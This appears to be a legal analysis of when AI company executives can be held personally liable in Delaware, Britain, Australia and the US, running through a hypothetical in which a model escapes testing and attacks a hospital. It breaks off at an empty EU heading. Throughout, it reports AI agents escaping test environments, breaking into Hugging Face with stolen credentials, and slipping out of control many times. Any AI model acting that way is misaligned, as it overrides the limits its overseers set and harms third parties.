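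A British director can be liable for negligence without acting in bad faith, and the company's constitution cannot excuse the director from that liability. On paper, this is much stricter than Delaware law. But directors owe these duties to the company, and a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a claim on its behalf. If the board does not want to sue and the company stays solvent, a breach may never reach a judge.

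In Australia, section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can ask a court to penalise those who don't, even if the company and all its shareholders were happy with their decision.

The leading example is *ASIC v Cassimatis (No 8)* (2016). A married couple ran Storm Financial, which advised people, including some with few assets who were close to retirement, to borrow heavily to invest in shares. The court found that the couple had breached section 180 because a reasonable director would have seen that this advice was likely to break the law and badly damage the company. They were liable even though they were the company's only shareholders. Each had to pay a A$70,000 penalty and was banned from managing companies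 for seven years.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI company whose tests put it in breach of the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict exactly how. It concludes that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they are proposing a system that would supply both, and no court has yet adopted the conclusion. Directors also have a defence under section 180(2) if they made an informed business judgment in good faith.

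Australia departs from the internal affairs rule. Under section 186, the duty of care extends to managers of a foreign company if their conduct is connected with its business or its acts in Australia. ASIC could try to use this section against an American executive whose company's agents entered an Australian system. It would have to persuade a court that an escape from a test in America was an act of the company in Australia.

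### A board that knows its models have escaped

Suppose the security chief's memo about the model's escape reaches the whole board before the launch. Under Delaware law, the directors cannot knowingly do nothing, though they are not required to cancel the launch. They need to find out whether the model is still active elsewhere, what it reached, and whether the company has broken the law or must notify anyone. They should then make someone responsible for the repair, decide whether testing and the launch can safely go ahead in the meantime, and check later that the repair worked.

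Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) similarly advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure problems are reported upwards, and keep records. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee of two directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it responded to the Hugging Face attack with stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly. If OpenAI's directors ordered those measures and followed up on them, a Caremark claim over a later escape would be difficult to win even if the measures failed.

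A shareholder suing after the hospital attack would first have to prove what the directors themselves knew, which would be difficult. In its complaint, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the July attack that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign might be bad faith, but missing one is at most careless. In either case, the person responsible may have been an engineer whose findings never reached the board. Shareholders can demand some of a company's internal records before suing, as Boeing's shareholders did, so board minutes are very important to both sides.

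The shareholder would also have to show that the first escape was the right kind of warning. The directors might call it a normal hazard of research, especially as the company may not have committed a crime. But Zurn's test also covers a company heading for serious harm, and a model's break-in to one firm's computers is a fairly specific warning that it may break into another's. Boeing's reports about stray tools and debris were not connected in this way to the missing bolts.

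Finally, the shareholder must prove that the directors consciously failed to respond, that this failure caused the attack on the hospital, and that the company lost money as a result. The shareholder must also overcome the board's right to decide whether the company sues. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that Delaware has no final decision applying Caremark to AI governance.

In the original version of the story, the directors saw only one line about the test in a slide deck. If they didn't understand it, they would probably escape liability in Delaware, because they were careless at worst. A British court could find them negligent for not asking about it, if anyone brought the claim. In Australia, ASIC could bring it, and a long board pack would be a weak defence. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), as Petrin reports, a federal judge said that directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they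 receive too much information to cope with, and warned against relying on AI summaries instead of reading it carefully.

The chief executive would face a greater risk of liability than the board in all three countries, because she had read the memo. If she kept it from the directors so that they would approve the date she had promised, even a Delaware company's charter could not protect her.

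## Which American laws can reach an AI executive in person?

Delaware law on directors' duties protects the company and its shareholders, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge the chief executive in the hospital example would need a different law. America's harshest rule for executives lets courts convict a person who knew nothing about the violation, but it comes from food and drug law and does not cover AI models as such. The main hacking statute covers only intentional break-ins. Consumer protection law and civil suits are easier to use against an individual, but neither can lead to prison.

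### Guilt without knowledge in food and drug law

In the early 1940s, Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded, and shipping them was a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Dotterweich, despite no evidence that he knew about the shipments. An appeals court overturned his conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

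Congress had made the shipment itself the offence, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone knew they were doing wrong. Because a company can act only through people, everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty too. The court accepted that this could be hard on an innocent manager, but thought Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on customers who couldn't. It also worried that businesses would treat a fine on the company alone as a licence fee. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that the statute never mentioned corporate officers.

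Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The leading case on how it works in a large company concerns Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Acme's president, John Park, about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found mouse and rat droppings throughout the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his head of legal affairs, who told him the manager in charge of Baltimore was dealing with it. When the inspectors came back in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

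Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where he said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975) and set out what a prosecutor must prove. The executive's position must have given him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and he must have failed to do so. Being president is not enough to convict. Executives must do more than fix problems as they come up, because their duty is mainly to set up measures that prevent them. Park's defense was weaker because he had been warned in the Philadelphia letter that his system of delegation didn't work.

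An executive can argue in her defense that she was powerless, since the statute does not require what is "objectively impossible". She has to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did have the power. The court suggested that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

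Prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly. Skadden (2018) notes that cases were rare for three decades after *Park*, and Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) adds that the Justice Department has rarely used it to seek prison for supervisors. In *DeCoster*, an exception, a father and son who ran an egg business were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak.

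### Why the doctrine does not cover AI models

The hospital example looks a lot like Park's case. The failed test corresponds to the Philadelphia letter, and the chief executive had more control over the launch than Park had over a warehouse floor. If Congress made it an offence to release a model that then breaks into someone's computer, she would be at serious risk of conviction. She might plead impossibility, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stay within its limits. The defence would probably fail, because she could have prevented the break-in by not releasing the model. An executive whose model escaped a well-isolated test in a way nobody had foreseen would have a better argument, although a prosecutor could reply that she didn't have to run the test.

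Congress has not banned shipments of dangerous AI models, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine cannot create that offence. Under *Dotterweich*, the doctrine determines who shares the guilt once a company has broken a certain kind of statute. Dotterweich was guilty because Congress had banned shipments of adulterated drugs. An AI executive could still fall under the doctrine if her company sold something that the FDA regulates, such as diagnostic software. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the Justice Department to develop new theories of criminal liability for AI, and thinks one will probably involve this doctrine.

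Environmental law is an example of what Congress could do for other industries. Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both define a "person", for criminal purposes, to include "any responsible corporate officer". According to *Ninth Circuit Rejects Narrow Interpretation of "Responsible Corporate Officer"* (1999), the appeals court in *United States v. Iverson* held that under the Clean Water Act the term covers anyone with authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if they never use that authority.

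But these acts usually require some fault. They punish knowing violations, and Venable (1999) reports that the Justice Department adopted a policy of prosecuting officers for such violations only under the stricter standard of one appeal decision, which did not accept an officer's position as a substitute for proof of what he knew. They also punish negligence, and that liability can extend quite far. Prosecutors won a conviction against a railway construction manager in Alaska who was off duty when a contractor punctured a pipeline and oil ran into a river. A similar offence of negligently releasing a model would be milder than the rule in *Park* but still much tougher than anything that now applies to AI.

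### The hacking statute needs somebody who meant to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, dates from 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide for Congress, counts seven categories of conduct that the act prohibits. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the attack on Hugging Face would look like an obvious case if people had carried it out. He said the published reports would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this as a summary of the case for holding the companies responsible.

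Prosecution is difficult when an AI agent breaks into a computer. If an employee does so intentionally, American law can hold the employer responsible for the employee's crime. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so unless a human intended the access, there may be no offence for which the company or its chief executive could be held responsible.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) focuses on the offence of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" causing damage as a result. It suggests the offence could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world. OpenAI ran its July test with reduced safeguards, in an environment with one link to outside software, and the models got out through a flaw in that link. But recklessness is enough only for the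 damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep the models in.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But he did intend the access, since he wrote the worm to get into other people's computers.

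Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a civil case in which a carmaker's remote update allegedly damaged its customers' cars. Porsche chose to send the update to those cars, whereas there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI told its models to hack and that it does not matter whose computer they hacked. This is probably the best argument under the current statute, but no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

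Former Justice Department officials mostly doubt that the statute fits. Leonard Bailey, who ran a cybersecurity unit there, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj called it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to a case. He says the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

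The current federal leadership does not seem eager to pursue AI executives. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude every leading laboratory. An executive order of June 2026 tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, but it cannot change what counts as illegal access. The order also prioritizes identity fraud, and Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* argues that the identity fraud statute suits autonomous attacks well because it covers the misuse of login credentials. OpenAI's agents did use stolen credentials at Hugging Face. But that statute also punishes only people who act knowingly, so charging an executive under it would face much the same problem.

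Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". An executive's liability would depend largely on whether an operator can be an individual or only a company. Bailey doubts that amending the law would help much, because lawmakers are supposed to write hacking laws without regard to the technology.

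### What a prosecutor would have to prove about the executive

Under Justice Department guidance, which Johnson quotes, a prosecutor in a CFAA case must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

In the hospital example, the security chief's memo would not be enough, because it proves only that the chief executive knew of a risk. If she also learned that the model was inside the hospital's system and left it running, a prosecutor could argue that the access from then on was intentional. The prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that her failure to stop the model counts as accessing the computer herself.

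Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, would set a lower bar for knowledge. He says that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do, and that further attacks are at least "knowing". California's case against OpenAI gives this some factual support. OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News. But Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness than for knowledge. An airline knows that one of its planes will probably crash some day, but that doesn't mean it crashes the plane knowingly. What OpenAI's engineers learned from the incidents also isn't evidence of what its chief executive knew, unless somebody told him about them.

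Deliberate ignorance protects an American executive no better than a British one. According to a Mondaq article on criminal liability for generative AI, prosecutors can prove knowledge through "willful blindness", where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts. Inattention alone does not count, so willful blindness is narrower than the British idea of neglect. A prosecutor would also struggle to treat the hypothetical chief executive as an accomplice, because aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and a wish to see it succeed. She wanted the launch to succeed, but she did not want the model to interfere with the hospital.

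If a patient died because the hospital had to turn people away, state homicide law might suit a prosecutor better than the CFAA, because reckless homicide does not require anyone to have intended a break-in. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The case shows that a state can bring such a charge over a product's design, but that it is hard to win, even with an ordinary car and a known defect. A prosecutor in an AI case would also have to show that the risk to life, and not just to data, was clear before the launch.

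Another danger is that prosecutors will charge whoever is easiest to convict. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to argue that blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. In an AI laboratory, that might be the engineer who started the test.

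Written records would therefore matter a great deal. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards before carrying it out, including the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. They see this as a good defence against a charge of recklessness, and they are probably right if the assessment was honest and the precautions were sensible. But a prosecutor could also learn from the document who made the decision and what that person knew, which gives a careless executive a reason to avoid creating one.

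Florida is criminally investigating OpenAI over crimes that people allegedly planned or tried to conceal with ChatGPT's help, including a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Investigators are examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour, why they designed it as they did, and how involved they were, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

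### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving a crime. Courts let it obtain an order against an individual who took part in the practice or had the authority to control it. To also make the individual pay money, the FTC generally has to show that they knew about the practice, were recklessly indifferent to it, or deliberately avoided finding out.

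A chief executive who chose the launch date clearly had authority over it, so the FTC would need the memo mainly to get money from her. The order could matter more to her than the money, because it can bind her personally and still apply after she moves to another company. The FTC usually cannot fine someone for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can seek penalties if she disobeys the order.

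The FTC would first have to show that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. Deception is easier to imagine, since the memo would be damning if the chief executive had assured customers that the model passed its safety tests. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers. Harm to hospital patients would qualify, but the main victim of the July attack was another technology company, Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported at the start of October 2026 that the FTC has been investigating AI companies' potential liability for harm to consumers.

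### Civil suits and state laws

Since June, Florida has expanded its suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman by asking the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. If the court grants it, Altman will lose some of his freedom to run the company long before anyone decides whether he must pay a penalty.

Private claimants have also made some progress, though more against companies than their leaders. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. At an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the company's AI models did not produce speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling matters to executives because they could have relied on the same defence against a similar claim, but it does not make any of them liable. Companies have also invoked Section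 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is still unclear whether it applies to chatbots.

California's AB 316 removes another defence. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer a civil claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Les Leopold, writing in Common Dreams, calls this an important precedent but notes that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the fault. If the hospital sued in California, the chief executive could not simply blame the model. She could still argue that she played no personal part in the break-in, or that nobody could have predicted it, although the memo would make the second argument harder to make. AB 316 applies only to civil cases, so it would not help a prosecutor.

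State laws specific to frontier AI penalise the company. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1m per violation if it fails to publish its safety framework, follow it, or report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act also penalises the developer. An executive may be the one who decides not to report an incident, but neither law sets a separate penalty for her. A $1m penalty is also tiny compared with the $300m delay in the earlier worked example.

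### The Florida and Sanders–Casar proposals

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the law could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes a system, including a business with practical control over the system's training or safety settings. A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and, in some cases, suspension of its business. Uthmeier has not proposed any penalty for executives.

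He also did not specify what a company must have known or intended to be guilty, which is the proposal's most important gap. If a company is guilty whenever its chatbot gives a criminal useful information, a careful developer is as guilty as a negligent one, and a distributor that cannot alter the model's behaviour could be guilty too. But if prosecutors must prove that the company knew of the user's plan, they will rarely succeed. It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover runaway agents. Uthmeier's examples involve a human criminal whom ChatGPT allegedly helped, whereas no human in the hospital example had a criminal purpose. In September his office was still working out the details with legislators, who must approve the proposal.

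*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish individuals directly. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Anyone who attempts to violate or get around these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. Prosecutors could act before a disaster, which avoids the weakness of penalties that depend on rare harm.

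The main difficulty is the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar include a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that today's best models already meet this description, and an executive could honestly disagree. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but people who build nuclear weapons know that they are doing so. Their summary of the bill also doesn't specify how much fault an individual must have, or whether the prison sentence is meant for chief executives or for any engineer who works on a banned system. Courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The pause would be easier to apply if the agency set a measurable threshold.

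Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

Congress could also choose something between the two. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI developers should face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. He is thinking mainly of companies, but if Congress modelled such an offence on food and drug law, courts might well apply *Park* to it. A chief executive with the power to stop a launch could then be guilty alongside her company. To defend herself, she would need to show that she responded to the first warning much better than Park did.

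## What personal penalties do Britain, the EU and China provide?

Britain can imprison some technology managers, mainly for misleading or defying a regulator. The EU's AI Act fines the company that provides a model, not the people who run it. China can fine managers and ban them from senior posts when their company mishandles personal data. None of these laws makes it a crime to approve the launch of a model that has failed a safety test. In the hospital example, they would apply to the chief executive only if she had also done something else wrong.

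### Which AI services the Online Safety Act covers

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates services where people share content with one another, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces it. Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media in mind, so it only partly covers AI products. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, and it neither searches several websites or databases for its answers nor generates pornography.

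A chatbot that searches the web may therefore count as a search service. Google and Meta also run YouTube and Facebook, which the Act clearly covers. Some people at frontier AI companies could therefore already be prosecuted under the Act, but the duties behind its criminal offences concern illegal content and children's safety rather than problems such as a model's escape from a test environment.

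### From a regulator's notice to a prosecution

Suppose the company in the hospital example also sells a chatbot that searches the web, and Ofcom wants to know how often it leads users to illegal material. Ofcom would start with an information notice, a legal demand for information. Under section 103, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure the company complies.

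A senior manager here means somebody with a significant role in deciding how the company complies with the Act, or in managing that work. The head of a small compliance team would qualify even if she had no influence over the rest of the business. The company chooses whom to name and must notify that person, explaining what could happen to them. It may well prefer to name a compliance manager rather than its chief executive. British banks, by contrast, have to assign responsibilities to senior people before anything goes wrong.

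If the company then ignores the notice, it commits an offence. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager is also guilty if she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent that offence. The prosecution must prove this failure. She has a defence if she did not know the company had named her, or if she was not a senior manager for long enough after the notice arrived to be expected to act. If she produces enough evidence to raise either defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

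If a company has simply failed to comply, section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets several conditions that must be met before anyone can prosecute the manager. Ofcom must first give the company a provisional notice that sets out the suspected breach. It must then issue a confirmation decision, its final finding, which tells the company what to do and by when. The company must miss that deadline. Ofcom must not have fined the company for the same failure, and there must be no order restricting the service or blocking access to it because of that failure. The maximum penalty for the manager is a fine.

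A company commits a more serious offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information, destroys or alters requested information to keep it from Ofcom, or deliberately encrypts its answer so that Ofcom cannot understand it. The named manager can go to prison for up to two years if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. Prosecutors do not have to wait for a provisional notice or a confirmation decision.

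The manager a company names to Ofcom can be liable without being dishonest. If the head of product knowingly gave her false figures for Ofcom and she passed them on without asking where they came from, the company's offence would depend on what he knew, but hers would depend on whether she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. She could therefore risk prison even if she believed the figures. This is a demanding standard for someone the company may have chosen because she was junior and it could manage without her.

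Ofcom can also summon individuals to answer questions during an investigation, including current and former officers and employees of the company. Refusing to attend or answer without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by a fine, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The power to question former employees could be useful in an AI case because the people who understood a failed test may have moved to another laboratory by the time anybody investigates.

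### A fine on the company can protect the manager

Once Ofcom has fined the company for an information offence, section 199 bars any prosecution of the named manager for failing to prevent it, so Ofcom has to choose between fining the company and prosecuting the manager.

Ofcom has good reasons to choose the fine. According to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, it can fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with $20bn in revenue, that is up to $2bn, and Ofcom does not have to prove its case in a criminal trial. Polinsky and Shavell would often use both penalties, but Parliament has made them alternatives for information offences.

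Prosecutors can also use section 202, which makes officers guilty of their company's offences under the Act, except those in Part 10, if the offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect. Workplace-safety law uses the same test. A chief executive can therefore be prosecuted even if the company did not name them to Ofcom. The section also applies to officers of companies incorporated abroad.

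A fine on the company protects these officers less than it protects named managers. If the company failed to answer, section 202 is subject to the same conditions as before, so a fine on the company rules out prosecuting its officers. But if the company gave false information, the bar on prosecuting individuals after a corporate fine mentions only the offence for named managers. On that wording, a chief executive who agreed to send Ofcom a false answer could still be prosecuted after her company had paid the fine. A court might decide that Parliament did not intend this difference.

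RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* correctly says that the Act stops short of wholesale criminal liability for directors. An executive can run a dangerous service without committing any of these offences if the company answers the regulator honestly and obeys its orders.

### Disobeying an order about children or intimate images

Section 138 of the Online Safety Act makes it an offence for a company to disobey certain orders from Ofcom. A company commits the offence if Ofcom confirms that it has breached a duty and tells it to take particular steps, and the company fails to take them without a reasonable excuse. The original breach is not enough. The offence covers certain duties to keep harmful content from children, and requirements about child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

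Since 29 June 2026, the same offence has covered intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. Section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires platforms to take such images down as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or somebody acting for them. Search engines have an equivalent duty. A company doesn't have to act if it considers that the image doesn't meet the legal definition of an intimate image, or that the person reporting it has no connection with the person shown.

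The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes this as a duty about platforms' "systems and processes". The Act similarly requires proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline. A company that misses the deadline for one image has therefore not necessarily broken the law, and that failure alone does not make its chief executive guilty of a crime.

Some accounts of the new law give the opposite impression. New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) reported a government warning that executives might face personal criminal liability if their platforms failed to remove images within 48 hours. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), which is closer to the law's text, says executives could face imprisonment if they fail to remove images after Ofcom has ordered them to.

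The new offence in section 100 applies to the "person" who receives Ofcom's decision, which will normally be the company. Executives become guilty of the same offence through section 202 if they consented to the company's disobedience, connived at it or caused it by neglect.

This rule is quite wide because it covers neglect. Suppose Ofcom orders a platform to repair its system for handling reports, and the chief executive then halves the team responsible for the repair. If she never asks whether the remaining staff can meet the deadline, a prosecutor could argue that her neglect caused the company to miss it. She would have a much better answer if she had asked, received a sensible plan and checked on its progress.

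The company can avoid prosecution for disobeying an order if Ofcom instead fines it for the same failure, or if an order restricts or blocks its service because of that failure. The relevant section protects "the person" who paid the fine or provides the service but doesn't mention officers, so it is unclear whether they would also be protected.

Henrietta Ronson, a lawyer at Corker Binning, told New Law Journal that the reform shifts the burden from victims to the people with operational control. She added that many of those people are outside Britain, which makes them harder to prosecute.

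### AI tools for making illegal images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains offences that apply directly to AI developers, without an order from Ofcom. Section 99 bans "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

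The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for this use. A prosecutor does not have to prove what the developer privately intended. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs would clearly meet this test. A general-purpose image model is harder to classify because it may be able to produce the same pictures, but most customers use it for something else. The answer could change if the company learned that many users were making these images and promoted the feature anyway.

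Developers also have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. The defendant has to prove that they took these steps, whereas under the Online Safety Act the prosecution has to prove that a named manager failed to take all reasonable steps. A company that releases an image model in Britain therefore has a strong reason to keep records of its filters, filter tests and responses to complaints.

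Officers are guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, but this time Parliament did not include neglect. A chief executive who knowingly lets her company sell a nudification tool can go to prison, but carelessly failing to notice the sales does not make her liable as an officer. She may still be guilty if she makes or supplies the tool herself.

A related offence covers AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke notes that it applies to companies and individuals, and covers possessing a tool as well as making or supplying one. It is aimed at models specially adapted to produce this material.

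These laws create a difficulty for responsible developers, because finding out whether a model can produce illegal images may require trying to produce them. The Act lets the government create a defence for testers it authorises and attach conditions to their authorisation. Breaking a condition can be an offence, punishable only by a fine. An executive would be wise to get authorisation before her safety team runs such tests, since good motives alone may not protect the testers.

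### Parliament's decision on chatbots

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, proposed amendments on harmful chatbots that would have gone much further. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, said in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that they would create strict offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, ban coercive design and make senior technology executives personally liable. He cited the death of Sewell Setzer, the teenager whose mother brought the *Garcia* case in Florida.

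The Lords had added the amendments, which would have made developers criminally liable if their chatbots turned out to be harmful, but MPs rejected them on 14 April 2026. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that MPs supported criminal liability for executives over intimate images in the same debate. That liability would apply to an executive whose company disobeyed a regulator.

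The minister, Sarah Jones, did not dispute that companies should design out the dangers. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) shows that she objected to how these amendments would do it and offered a report on the government's progress by the end of the year. Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments but lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

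Parliament instead gave ministers the power to write rules later. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or assist "priority offences". These are the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most important for online services to prevent. Both Houses must approve the new rules. Ministers had to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they had already laid draft rules before Parliament.

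Ministers can use this power to make AI services "regulated services" under the Online Safety Act. The power does not mention executives, but the Act's offences for named managers and neglectful officers apply to providers of regulated services, so they would then cover chatbot companies as well, unless ministers decided otherwise. The rules can also cover AI services provided from abroad if they have sufficient links with Britain.

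They would probably still not cover the hospital example, because the chief executive's model did not generate illegal content for a user and nobody was using it to commit a crime. An unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory's test environment would be even further from the rules' purpose, because it may not be an internet service. Ministers would need a different law for both cases.

Ofcom also seems to be waiting for legislation. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that in October 2026 the regulator decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the types of content the Act treats as harmful to children. It reasoned that new laws might deal with the subject.

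### How section 250 applies to foreign companies

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, which makes a company guilty of its senior managers' crimes, also applies to companies incorporated outside Britain, as O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) stresses to clients.

An exception covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad and would not have been an offence if the company had done it itself. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Benson, Good and colleagues, 2026) cites the government's explanation that some British criminal laws apply to British citizens wherever they are, and that an American company should not become guilty of a crime in America merely because the manager who committed it holds a British passport. The exception would not help a Delaware company whose head of product lied to a British hospital at a meeting in London, because some of the conduct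 took place in Britain.

A crime can fall within a manager's authority even if the company never authorised it. Benson and colleagues give the example of a chief financial officer who makes false statements about the company's accounts. Making statements about the accounts is part of the job, so the company is guilty even though nobody told the officer to lie. The head of product's sales pitch to the hospital would be similar.

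For many of the offences that section 250 now covers, the company also cannot negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it accepts conditions and avoids a conviction, because these agreements are available only for certain economic crimes. A company that reports a senior manager's crime provides evidence of its own guilt and may get no deal in return, so it has more reason to defend the manager, or to argue that somebody too junior to be a senior manager was responsible. However, Benson and colleagues think that a strong compliance programme would count heavily in a company's favour when prosecutors decide whether to charge it.

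Section 250 can also make it easier to convict a second manager. Suppose the head of a company's image products knowingly supplies a nudification tool, and a director finds out and lets it continue. The head of image products commits the offence. If he is a senior manager acting within his authority, section 250 makes the company guilty too. Because the director connived at the company's offence, section 99 makes her guilty as well. A prosecutor pursuing the director no longer needs to show that the company's "directing mind" was behind the crime. The same reasoning should apply to other offences with a consent or connivance clause, including those in workplace-safety law.

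### The EU's AI Act

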